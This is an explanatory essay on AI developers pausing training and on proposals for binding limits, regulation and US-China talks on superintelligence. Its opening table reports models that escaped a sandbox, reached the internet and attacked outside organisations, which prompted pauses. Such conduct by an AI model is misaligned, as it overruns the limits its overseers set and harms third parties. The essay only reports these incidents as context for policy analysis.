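| Start | Company | What it stopped | Length | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks | A model escaped its sandbox |
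| August | Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and some risky training | Several weeks for the training | Its models attacked outside organisations |
| September | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | A model reached the internet |
| November | Anthropic | The main training of its next model | At least six weeks | To improve security and alignment |

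These cases show that companies can pause despite competition. OpenAI stopped twice in two months, and Anthropic's last delay did not follow an accident. Pausing may also hurt companies less than they fear. Anthropic announced the delay only two weeks after going public, and its shares rose more than 10% in trading that day, though they were recovering from a fall.

But each company paused alone, for weeks, and mostly to fix a known fault. None had to keep up a pause for a year while a rival overtook it. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, and gave no sign of waiting for other companies. If safety work cuts the risk by a relative 5% a year, a six-week pause lowers a 20% risk to about 19.9%.

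Withholding a model from the public does even less to slow AI, because its owner can still use it to build the next one. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed Amodei's September essay but said research was unlikely to slow. Amodei wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in research on future models. Anthropic now waits 14 days, except for safety work, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out how much shorter this voluntary period is. If a company needs four months to build each model with help from the last, a 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to seven months at most, and a 14-day wait to about four and a half. The actual delay would be smaller, since the older model could keep helping during the wait.

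### Limits that bind everyone

Company leaders have increasingly asked for common rules. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits on capability that no developer would cross until people could understand and monitor AI well enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that the limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be. Such limits would stop the leaders first and let others catch up, so a leader would agree to them only if it valued the extra time more than its lead.

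Eight days later, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. On the same day, Amodei set out five principles for a law, including independent audits, embedded evaluators and safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further. He wants the government to be able to block a model.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of such rules and start-ups cannot. This is a good objection to rules that cover every small model, but a much weaker one to rules that cover only the few companies that can afford frontier training. Others think Amodei asks for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes a bill by Senator Bernie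 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently outlaw superintelligence.

So far no government has limited the pace. On 29 September the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. In early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) found "no new laws, no real enforcement". In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects the prospects for legislation to change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. But Trump can veto a bill. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he told a summit in Shenzhen in November that America opposes anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence, though he added that "we have to watch it".

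The United States and China have at least begun to talk. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said before the November summit that the dialogue aims to prevent misunderstandings, share good methods of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. He also said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, though no written statement included this.

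None of these aims would slow either country down. The reporting channel could still help with a later agreement, because each government would learn about accidents that the other might otherwise have hidden. If those accidents convinced both governments that racing on while the other slowed down was too dangerous, even if it meant winning, neither would want to break a joint slowdown. Inspectors would then only have to reassure each government that the other was complying.
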